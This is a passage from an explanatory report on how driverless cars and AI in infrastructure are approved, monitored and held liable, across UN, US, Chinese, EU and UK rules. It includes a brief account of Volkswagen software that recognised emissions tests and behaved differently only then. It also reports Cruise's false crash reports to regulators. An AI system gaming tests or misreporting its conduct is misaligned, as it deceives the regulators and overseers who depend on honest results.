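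The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote, that would have required them to document what each simulation tool covers and identify its limitations. This is a sensible demand, because a simulator that does not model floods cannot provide evidence about driving in them.

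An automated driving system cannot rely on software that modifies itself in real time, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). If a car changed its own software as it drove, it would no longer be running the version the authority had reviewed. Companies can still train new versions on data from the fleet and send them out as updates.

### Monitoring after approval

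Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them, store safety-relevant data and report significant safety events, such as crashes. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal that would also require companies to report systematic or repeated departures from the driving requirements, even without a crash, and cases in which remote assistance did not work as the safety case described. A single event would have to be reported if it revealed an unreasonable risk.

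Under such guidance, Waymo's repeated school bus violations and the wrong answer in Austin would presumably have been reportable. But a company can report only what it detects, and smooth but illegal driving is the hardest kind to detect. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) described safety assessment of cars in use as still conceptual in April 2026, and noted that periodic vehicle inspections were not designed for this technology. An inspector in a garage can measure brake wear but cannot determine how the car will respond to a row of cones.

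The guidance is not binding and is still changing. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an index that was compiled with the help of language models and describes itself as not authoritative, reports that a UN working group approved a version in September and that a revised one followed in November. It also reports that seven parties, including China, the EU and the US, have proposed at least two rounds of amendments to the rules themselves, with the last drafts due by January 2029.

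### How the rules bind countries

The two sets of rules are nearly the same but have different legal effects, because they belong to different treaties.

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, including the EU, Japan and the UK. When one country approves a vehicle type under the regulation, the others that apply it must accept the approval. The regulation was not yet law when newspapers reported it as adopted in June. A notice dated 30 July gave the parties six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them, meaning at least 13, object. Otherwise it takes effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have opted out. Failure seems unlikely, since *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (The Korea Herald) reports that the parties that voted in June were unanimous.

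Mutual recognition makes it much cheaper to sell a car in many countries, but it also means that a single authority's mistake can spread to all of them. At a drafting session in January, Switzerland asked whether authorities that receive an approval from elsewhere would also have certain powers in the regulation. The British representative replied that only the authority granting the approval would have them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A company could therefore look for the least demanding authority. Reviewing a safety case takes much more judgement than measuring a headlamp, so authorities are likely to differ more than they do for ordinary car parts.

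Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the US, China and Canada. It does not provide for mutual recognition and has no force in a country until that country writes it into its own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start a process to adopt all or part of a new regulation. A party that decides it cannot must give its reasons in writing. American support in the June vote therefore does not mean American companies will have to write safety cases.

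### Who checks the car first

| | Before driverless use | Afterwards | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US (federal) | The company certifies that the vehicle meets equipment standards; nobody approves the driving | Crash reports, defect investigations and recalls | In force |
| California | The company needs state permits for testing, deployment and passenger service | The state can restrict or suspend permits | In force |
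| China | Reviewers check the company and its safety documents; a third party runs tests | The company manages safety throughout the product's life | New types from 1 July 2027, all types from 1 July 2028 |
| European Union | An authority approves the type of vehicle | The company reports data from use | In force since 2022 for fully automated vehicles |
| UK | The government authorises the vehicle and licenses its operator | Both remain under supervision | Full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |

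### Permission to leave out the pedals

In the US, car makers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale, but it can test vehicles afterwards, investigate defects and force a recall. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts, and as of May 2026 no federal safety rule covered automated driving itself, Inside Global Tech reports.

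As a result, federal law oddly requires closer review of missing pedals than of whether a car will stop for a child. A company can add self-driving software to a conventional car with a steering wheel and pedals without federal permission for the software. But a company that designs a vehicle without those controls may need an exemption, because some standards assume that a driver is there to use them. Zoox needed an exemption before it could charge for rides, and received it in July 2026. Such exemptions normally cover at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

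Tesla first decides for itself whether its Cybercab, which also lacks these controls, meets the standards. NHTSA can only question that decision afterwards, as it did in September 2026. In September 2025, NHTSA announced plans to amend standards written for human drivers, including those on gear selection, windscreen wipers and lights. The changes would remove pointless obstacles, since a car with no driver has little need for a clear view through the windscreen, but they would not add any check on how the car drives.

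Congress could add a requirement, but it has struggled to pass a law on driverless cars. In 2017, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised the limit on exemptions to as many as 100,000 vehicles a year and required companies to submit safety assessments. The Senate never voted on it.

NHTSA's main source of information is a 2021 order that requires companies to report crashes, the most serious within days. Much of the public evidence about driverless cars exists because of this order. But it covers only crashes, so a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything can go unreported. Self-certification would also be a poor match for the UN approach. A manufacturer can measure a braking distance and certify the result, but whether a car is "at least as safe as a competent and careful driver" is a judgement that somebody else ought to check.

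### California's permits

California fills part of the gap. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, and its Public Utilities Commission decides who may carry passengers for money. Since July 2026, the police have also been able to send a company a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before that, officers had nobody to give a ticket to. (New duties to emergency services began at the same time.)

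The strongest argument for permits is that a regulator can withdraw them. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026, six days after three of them had driven into a construction zone. The state did not first have to prove a defect and wait for a remedy, as in a federal recall, and a federal recall for the same problem had already failed once. But the cars had all the necessary permits at the time, so the permits had not prevented the incident.

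### China's new standard

China's first mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, requires three checks, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. Reviewers assess whether the company can manage safety, audit its safety documents, and have a third party run confirmatory tests in simulation, on a proving ground and on roads. The first two checks resemble those in the UN rules, but China gives third-party testing a larger role and adds scenarios based on Chinese traffic. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard does not cover automated parking.

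The version sent for approval in June 2026 also addressed the kind of failure seen in Wuhan. It would have required the car to choose a reasonable response by itself when communications became unstable or remote assistance failed, according to 凤凰网科技. The final text covers remote assistance, TechNode reports, but its wording may differ from the draft's. How much this requirement helps depends on what counts as reasonable, because a car that stops in the middle lane of a ring road is also responding by itself.

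A separate proposal, a draft revision of China's road traffic law, would require an automated vehicle to pass a test of whether it obeys traffic rules before a company could get permission to produce it. A qualified institution would run the test. Officials published draft test methods for consultation in September. If the law passes in this form, China will probably rely more on fixed tests than any other large market.

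### Approval in the European Union and the UK

The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The text on EUR-Lex requires a safety management system, sets criteria for judging the manufacturer's safety concept and simulation results, and requires reports to authorities on how the vehicles perform in use. The new UN rules have the same main elements, so they extend European authorities' existing approach more than they change it. The EU initially limited each type to a small series, which for passenger cars means 1,500 a year, enough for a pilot but too few for a fleet the size of Waymo's.

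The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The principles must also make British roads safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. This second condition is unusual because it concerns the combined effect of all the cars. Cars that each drive as well as a careful human could still make the roads less safe if thousands of them blocked ambulances.

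The Act also distinguishes between the company responsible for how the vehicle drives and the licensed operator that oversees journeys with nobody in charge on board. In June 2025, the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. Companies in the pilots need a permit, and local licensing bodies have a say over services that resemble taxis.

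### AI in traffic control and utilities

The EU AI Act largely leaves cars to vehicle-approval law, but it classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

The developer of such a system must assess its risks, control the quality of its training data, document how it works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The operator must assign competent staff to that oversight and monitor the system. If a failure seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the developer must report it within two days of learning of it. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

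The Act is less strict than the label "high-risk" suggests. Developers of infrastructure systems generally assess their own compliance without an outside body, much as American car makers do. The Act also mostly exempts systems already in service when its duties take effect, unless their design later changes significantly.

It is also unclear which systems count as safety components. The Act's original text defines a safety component as one that has a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A learned controller that sets pumps to save energy has no safety function, but it could overheat a room if it failed. The Act's introductory text suggests a narrower meaning, with examples such as water-pressure monitors and fire alarms. The controller might therefore fall outside the rules, even though its mistakes could do more damage than a faulty monitor would.

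The Act does not apply to devices that only follow rules people wrote, because these are not AI under its definition. It would therefore not cover the relays, timers and inverters behind the large grid failures in Spain, Virginia and California. Grid rules on staying connected deal with these devices better. The Act may prevent some future accidents, but it probably would not have prevented the best-documented ones so far.

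### Arguments or fixed tests?

The UN rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, as Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise notes that the draft set no single, clear-cut measure of performance.

The best argument for this approach is that a fixed test covers too little. Suppose an authority draws 50 traffic situations at random and fails any car that makes a mistake. A car that mishandles 1 situation in 10 would pass only about once in 200 attempts, so the test is good at catching terrible software. But a car that mishandles 1 in 100, which is still far too dangerous for a city, would pass 60% of the time.

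A published test is weaker still, because companies can prepare for it. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test and reduced emissions only then. Even without cheating, if a driverless car company kept adjusting its software until the car passed 50 known situations, the result would be little evidence of how the car would handle a new one.

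The main argument for fixed tests is that a company seeking approval writes its own safety case, knows far more about the software than the reviewer, and can present the evidence in the best light. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. The result of a track test doesn't depend on how persuasive the company is. The test is also the same for every company, and a small authority can run it without hundreds of specialists.

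Given the arithmetic, it seems best to use fixed tests to reject bad software and safety cases to assess the cars that pass. The authority should choose the exact speeds and distances after the company has submitted its software, so that the company can't tune the software to the test. A failed test should also count against the safety case as a whole. If the company predicted that the car would stop for a pedestrian and it doesn't, the authority has good reason to doubt the company's other predictions. China's combination of audits and third-party tests comes closest to this approach, but it has no track record yet.

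Publishing more of each safety case would also help. A company's reviewers are few and may think alike, so outside engineers, cyclists' groups and fire departments could look for doubts they missed. Companies will object that this reveals trade secrets, which is a fair reason to withhold source code but a much weaker reason to withhold whether the simulated remote staff always gave the right answer.

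### Does anybody test a whole fleet?

No regime described here seems to require a test of many cars failing at once. Type approval covers a type of vehicle, and a hundred cars of an approved type can still all stop when they lose their connection. Assessments under the EU AI Act cover each AI system separately and don't examine how a thousand controllers affect each other.

Some rules come close. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that since October 2026, Shanghai has required one remote safety officer for each driverless test or demonstration vehicle, though with approval an officer may cover up to three. In the earlier illustration of a blackout, 800 cars shared 40 remote staff and waited about 34 minutes for each answer. With one officer for every three cars, they would have 267. Each car needs 2 minutes of help after every 6 minutes of driving, so the 800 cars would make at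 most 100 requests a minute, and 267 officers could answer about 133. The queue would almost vanish if the officers could answer such requests.

This protection is expensive, since a company with one employee for every three cars saves much less on labour than it hoped. It would also not help in a failure like Wuhan's, where the cars apparently lost contact. Shanghai's second rule requires the company to send somebody to a stranded car within 15 minutes. This is reasonable for one car, but a hundred stranded at once could require nearly a hundred crews, which no company would keep waiting for an event that might happen once in several years.

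Safety cases could cover fleets if regulators asked for it. *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from MISRA, a British-based group that writes guidelines for vehicle software, sets out claims about a transport service as well as a vehicle. A claim about the service could cover remote staff, hotlines and recovery crews. One such claim would be that no car blocks a live lane for more than ten minutes during a citywide power cut.

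Testing part of such a claim would be fairly cheap. A regulator could send the remote assistance centre recorded requests at the rate expected in a blackout, ring the emergency hotline at the same time, and measure how long each takes to answer. No car would have to leave the depot. A second test could disconnect a few dozen cars at once on a closed site and check where they stop. The first test would probably have found the weaknesses that San Francisco's blackout exposed, and the second might have shown in advance what Wuhan's cars would do. Both tests would cover only the emergencies the regulator had thought of, so they would need to change from year to year.

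## Who answers for harm when nobody was driving?

When a driverless car hurts somebody, the company behind it usually pays, but a criminal court is unlikely to convict anyone. Answering for harm can mean compensating the victim, paying a penalty to a regulator, being convicted of a crime, or explaining what happened. A victim with hospital bills may not care whether the money comes from a careless company or a blameless insurer, but a conviction normally requires somebody who behaved badly. The explanation matters in every case because courts and regulators can do little until they know what the car did and why.

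### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the things learning machines do. He assumes that people are responsible only for what they control, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With an ordinary machine, the instructions determine who had control. If somebody burns down their house with a candle that works normally, they are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

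A learning machine changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The building's owner did not choose this behaviour and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of what they do.

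The argument fits robotaxis less well than it fits lifts. Robotaxi software generally changes only when the company decides to release a new version, not while the car is driving. The company can't predict every action, but it can know that a type of mistake keeps happening. By late 2025, Waymo knew that its cars were wrongly passing school buses, even though it couldn't have predicted which bus they would pass next, and it chose to keep operating at school times.

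Some failures also have ordinary causes. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a tiny rounding discrepancy could make a diagnostic check report an error in the car's estimated location. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Even on Matthias's account, the manufacturer is responsible for this crash, as with the exploding candle.

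Another reply is that the law can assign responsibility in advance, regardless of who is to blame. An employer usually has to pay when a delivery driver, while working, carelessly hits somebody, even if the employer chose and trained the driver well. Legislators can make a robotaxi company pay on the same basis. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, likewise treat the assignment of responsibility for learning robots as a matter of policy. Matthias himself notes that taxes and insurance already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. This reply works well for compensation but does less for a bereaved family who want somebody to have done wrong and to admit it.

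### Blaming the nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes almost the opposite problem, in which a person who had little control gets the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the safety operator. Two months later, investigators reported that Uber's software had failed and that the Volvo's own automatic braking was disabled while that software controlled the car. Elish also points to decades of research showing that people are bad at suddenly taking over from a machine they have been watching,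 so it is fair to ask whether the operator's job was reasonable.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged the operator with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The case only partly supports Elish. The NTSB found that the operator had been distracted by her phone and that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash, so she deserved some of the blame. But the NTSB also criticised how Uber assessed risks and supervised operators, and no manager was convicted. Elish's idea helps explain why the blame stopped at the operator.

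A robotaxi has no safety operator, so the nearest human may be a remote assistant. One such assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus's signals were off, but the company had designed a system that let the car act on a single wrong answer. Elish suggests that other drivers can take the blame too. If a driverless car brakes unexpectedly, a driver who hits it from behind will normally be at fault, even if the car's behaviour contributed.

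### Cruise's penalties were for its reports

After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, regulators punished the company mainly for how it described the crash. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost its California permits after claims that it had paused a video of the crash before the dragging. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise's crash reports had left out the dragging. California's Public Utilities Commission fined the company $112,500 for misleading the commission. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

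These penalties add up to about $2.1 million. Cruise reportedly settled with the pedestrian for $8 million to $12 million, roughly four to six times as much. Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise more than either, because it never regained permission to operate without a human driver in California, and General Motors eventually stopped funding the robotaxi service.

It makes sense to punish false reports severely, because recalls depend on honest reports and a regulator can show that a report omitted a fact much more easily than it can show that a planner's decision was unreasonable. But if Cruise had described the dragging fully on the first day, it might have paid no fine for software that pulled over with a person under the car.

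The settlement also meant that no court had to decide whether that software was defective. Uber had also settled quickly with Herzberg's family. No trial verdict seems to have been reported on an injury caused by a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. Companies have good reasons to settle such cases, since a trial can set an unwelcome precedent and put their internal records in front of a jury.

### The verdict against Tesla

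The most important recent verdict, *Benavides v. Tesla*, concerned Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needs a human to watch the road. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

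In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The $42.6 million in compensation was Tesla's 33% share of about $129 million in total losses.

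The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the case as pending in August. The Chamber and other business groups argue that the verdict would expand product liability law by requiring car makers to adopt features that are not industry standard. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

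The verdict is an uncertain guide to robotaxi cases. Jurors assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to McGee, but a robotaxi has no driver to share it. If a driverless car had caused the same crash alone, the company could have owed the whole $129 million. But the plaintiffs argued for punitive damages on the grounds that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let people use it on unsuitable roads. That argument would be harder to make against a robotaxi company, which does not ask its passengers to supervise the car.

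The case also shows why it matters who holds crash data. The Washington Post reported after the trial that Tesla had said it could not find key data, and that an expert working for the plaintiffs then recovered it from the car's computer. Few victims could afford such an expert, and the expert could not have recovered anything if the computer had been destroyed.

### The UK names a company in advance

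The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* addresses the responsibility gap by identifying who is responsible before the car drives. A company, which the Act calls the self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a licensed operator runs journeys with nobody in charge on board. Both must be of good repute and good financial standing.

Some vehicles will have a "user-in-charge", who sits where they could take the controls but is not driving. This person commits no offence if the car speeds or drives through a red light while it is driving itself. The immunity ends if the time allowed to respond to a takeover request has run out, or if the user has tampered with the car to make it drive itself where it shouldn't. It does not cover parking offences, unpaid tolls or being drunk.

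The UK Parliament requires a user who claims immunity to prove that the system was driving at the time and, in most cases, that the time to take over had not run out. The best evidence is in the car's data, which the user probably can't read without the company's help. If the company's interests differ from the user's, the immunity could protect the user much less in practice than it appears to.

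The Act's criminal offences for companies resemble the case against Cruise. A company that gives the government false safety information, or fails to provide required information, commits an offence, and an individual can be imprisoned for up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a certain kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures somebody. A prosecutor therefore has to prove only what the company failed to disclose and what the disclosure would have revealed, not that anybody could have predicted the car's particular action.

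Senior managers are guilty too if they agreed to the offence or connived in it. Companies may also have to nominate somebody responsible for the information, and that person shares the company's guilt unless they can prove they took all reasonable precautions. This prevents everybody from blaming somebody else, but it could create a new crumple zone, because a nominated compliance officer may know only what the engineers choose to pass on. The person must consent to the nomination, which gives some protection, though perhaps not much to an employee who wants to keep their job.

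The UK relies on a 2018 law that makes insurers compensate people hurt by automated vehicles, as Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. This helps victims because they don't have to understand the software to get paid. By June 2026, the government had not listed any vehicle under the 2018 law, according to Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), so nobody knows how well the system works. The government also cannot authorise any vehicle under the 2024 Act until Parliament has approved its safety principles, which were still a draft that month.

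### California's ticket without a driver

When a police officer in California sees a driverless car break a traffic law, there is no driver to name on a ticket, so the officer issues the company a notice of noncompliance, which does not carry the consequences of a ticket. The officer tells the remote operator and either leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or gives it to a company employee who comes to the scene. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires the company to forward the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. A company that fails to do so may lose its permit.

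The California State Assembly points out two weaknesses. The rules set no penalty for a company that receives a notice, whereas a human driver would be fined and could eventually lose their licence. The police also don't have to send the department a copy, so it is unclear how the department would find out if a company failed to forward a notice. Having officers file a copy electronically would fix the second problem at little cost.

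The first is harder, because a count of violations means something different for a fleet than for one driver. If each of 1,000 cars received one notice every two years (an illustrative figure), the company would collect 500 a year. A person with 500 tickets in a year should not be driving, but many human drivers would be pleased to have the record of any one of these cars. The department needs to look at notices per mile and at whether the same violation recurs after a software update.

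The notices can also lead to better evidence, because after receiving one the department can ask for video, the car's speed and acceleration, its steering and braking commands, and its distance from the things it might have hit. The department can then use the notice and this data to decide whether to suspend the company's permit or only reduce its fleet, operating hours or area.

### Easier proof in the European Union

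The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It requires manufacturers to pay for harm their defective products cause, even if they were not careless, and it explicitly counts software as a product. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects introduced by updates they supply later.

The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. This could be impossible for a cyclist if it means finding the cause of a mistake among billions of numerical weights. The directive therefore lets a court presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut this presumption. If the claim is plausible, the court can also order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and may presume a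 defect if the company refuses.

Judges will still have to decide what counts as a defect. The test is roughly whether the product is as safe as people are entitled to expect. Suppose a fleet has 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but one of its cars hits a cyclist in a way that almost no human would have done. The manufacturer will cite the fleet's overall record, but the cyclist seems to have the better case, because a good average does not make a particular dangerous flaw acceptable. But if every mistake counted as a defect, the company would have to pay for almost any crash its car caused, and the defect requirement would hardly limit its liability.

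The directive also allows only individuals to claim compensation, and they cannot claim for property they use solely for professional purposes. A factory that loses a day's production in a blackout would therefore have to rely on other law. Cars on the market before December remain under the old rules, and it may be unclear how those rules apply to a car that gets new software afterwards.

### Pricing a fleet with little history

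Whoever is liable will want insurance, and insurers normally set prices using years of claims. A robotaxi fleet in a new city has almost none. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, starts from a standard solution, which is to blend the city's own crash rate with the average for all cities:

blended rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × overall rate

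The weight Z equals w/(w + K), where w is the distance driven in the city, so it rises from 0 toward 1 as the fleet drives more there. K is larger when results within a city fluctuate a lot and smaller when cities really differ from each other. Jang's weights imply that K is about 56 million miles, so a city's own record gets half the weight only once the fleet has driven that far there.

Between June 2025 and April 2026, Waymo's cars had 74 reported crashes in Austin over an estimated 7.29 million miles, or 10.15 per million miles. The rate across four cities was 5.59. A blended rate averages a city's own rate with the four-city rate, giving the city's own rate more weight the more miles its cars have driven. Austin's own rate gets a weight of 7.29/(7.29 + 56), or 0.115, so its blended rate is 0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59, or about 6.1. Phoenix, with 47 million miles, gets a weight of 0.455,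 so blending raises its rate from 2.90 to 4.37.

These figures count reportable crashes regardless of fault, and only a small share lead to a successful claim. An earlier study found about 0.43 liability claims per million miles, roughly 8% of the crash rate. If that ratio held in Austin and the average claim cost $50,000 (an illustrative figure), the blended rate would imply about 0.49 claims per million miles, or 2.4 cents a mile. Austin's own rate would imply about 4 cents a mile.

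The lower price may be too low. If Austin's true rate were 6.1, about 45 crashes would be expected there, and chance alone would almost never produce the 74 that occurred. The formula gives Austin so little weight because crash rates within cities varied a lot between quarters and software versions. That variation could come from real changes in risk or from errors in the mileage, which Jang had to estimate from Waymo's announcements.

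The paper also proposes a more elaborate method that gives the most weight to data from similar cities, so an estimate for Boston relies heavily on San Francisco. With only four cities, it did no better than simpler methods, and a simulation suggests that it would need about twelve cities to show an advantage. The method predicts 1.18 crashes per million miles for Boston, with a 95% range from 0.14 to 8.28. Even the central figure is doubtful, because it is less than half the rate in the safest of the four cities. It is probably this low because the prediction does not assume the software version in use during about 99% of the recorded crashes. An insurer that relied on this prediction could charge far too little.

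Software updates are a deeper problem for insurers. With human drivers, one customer's bad year tends to be offset by another's good one. But an update that doubles the crash rate would do so in every city that receives it, so insuring more cars from the same fleet doesn't spread the risk. The company has mileage and claims data for each software version, which the public data mostly lack. An insurer could ask to see those records and reserve the right to change the price after a major release.

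### Forty plants and no culprit

Insurance and lawsuits work badly when many owners each contribute a little to the harm. In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, many generators disconnected, often with unsuitable settings. A person hurt in the blackout who wanted to sue would have to say which generators had caused it.

Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's mistake. Suppose a grid collapses if it loses more than 1,500 MW, and 40 plants of 50 MW each, all with the wrong settings, disconnect at once. The grid loses 2,000 MW. If any one plant had stayed connected, the grid would still have lost 1,950 MW and collapsed, so each of the 40 owners can truthfully argue that their plant made no difference.

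If only 31 plants had had the wrong settings, the grid would have lost 1,550 MW. If any one of them had been set correctly, the grid would have lost exactly 1,500 MW and survived. Each owner would have caused the blackout and might be liable for all of it. An owner's liability would therefore depend on how many other owners had made the same mistake, and it would disappear if more of them had.

In 1980, California's Supreme Court let people harmed by the drug DES claim damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because the victims could not prove which company had made the pills their mothers took. If a court applied the same approach here, each of the 40 owners would pay 50/2,000, or 2.5%, of the damage.

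Blame is harder to assign in a real blackout, because the megawatts a plant disconnects are a poor measure of its responsibility. A small plant that disconnects first may raise the voltage and cause several larger ones to disconnect, and the larger plants' settings may have been legal. The grid operator may also have had too little voltage-lowering equipment switched on. The order of events can be uncertain too. Two of the large losses in Spain were only one second apart, so if two plants' clocks differed by more than that, the effect could appear before the cause in their logs.

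### Who should pay, and who keeps the record

Making the operator liable seems best for robotaxis. The operator decides where the cars drive, when to release an update and how many remote staff to employ, so it can do the most to prevent harm. Victims would have one company to claim from, and the operator could recover money from a sensor supplier or the driver of another car if they were at fault. The main objection is that the operator would sometimes pay for harm it could not have prevented. But it earns money from every ride, and it can insure itself more easily than a pedestrian can.

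A shared fund makes more sense for power grids, because it can pay victims without proof of which plant caused the blackout. It could not cover every loss, though. If owners of 100,000 MW of equipment paid €500 a year per megawatt, the fund would collect €50 million a year. After a national blackout affecting ten million households, that would be €5 each, so the fund should concentrate on deaths, injuries and other serious harm. Owners would also have less reason to be careful if they all paid the same rate. Those who had their settings checked could pay less, and those who broke the rules could still face penalties, which do not require proof that a particular plant caused the blackout.

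Both arrangements need reliable logs, and at present the party with the most to lose usually holds them.

| | Who holds the logs | Who else can get them |
|---|---|---|
| US (federal) | The company | NHTSA, in an investigation; a victim, through a lawsuit |
| California | The company | The DMV can request video and driving data after a notice |
| UK | The self-driving entity and the licensed operator | The government, by formal notice; insurers, if regulations require it |
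| European Union | Usually the manufacturer or operator | A court can order disclosure once a claim is plausible |
| Power grids | Each owner and the grid operator | Investigators, who may struggle to obtain them |

The UK Parliament has gone furthest towards making companies hand over their records. Destroying or altering information to keep it from an investigation is a crime, and officials can require employees to answer questions, even if they are abroad. Prosecutors generally cannot use those answers against the employees in a criminal trial unless the employees lied. This makes some convictions less likely, but it is probably worthwhile because it produces better explanations of what went wrong, which can protect everyone else on the road with cars running the same software.

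Lawmakers could also make logs harder to alter. After any crash or long stop, the car could automatically send a regulator a hash, a short code calculated from the log. The hash reveals nothing about the log's contents, but if anybody changes the log later, the hash will no longer match. This would be cheap, and companies could hardly object that it exposed trade secrets. The hash would not help if the car never recorded the important facts, so the law would also have to specify what to record and how long to keep it. Power plants would also need clocks that agree to within a few milliseconds.

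Many incidents will never lead to a lawsuit or a penalty, so an explanation may be the only form of accountability. Smith cites two pets that Waymo's cars killed and a stowaway whom a car failed to detect in its trunk. He wants the company's engineers and researchers to be much more involved in talking and listening to local communities about such events. A company's lawyers will probably advise against this, because plaintiffs could use anything an engineer admits as evidence. Legislators could reduce that fear by preventing plaintiffs from using a prompt public explanation as proof of fault, while still letting them use the logs.
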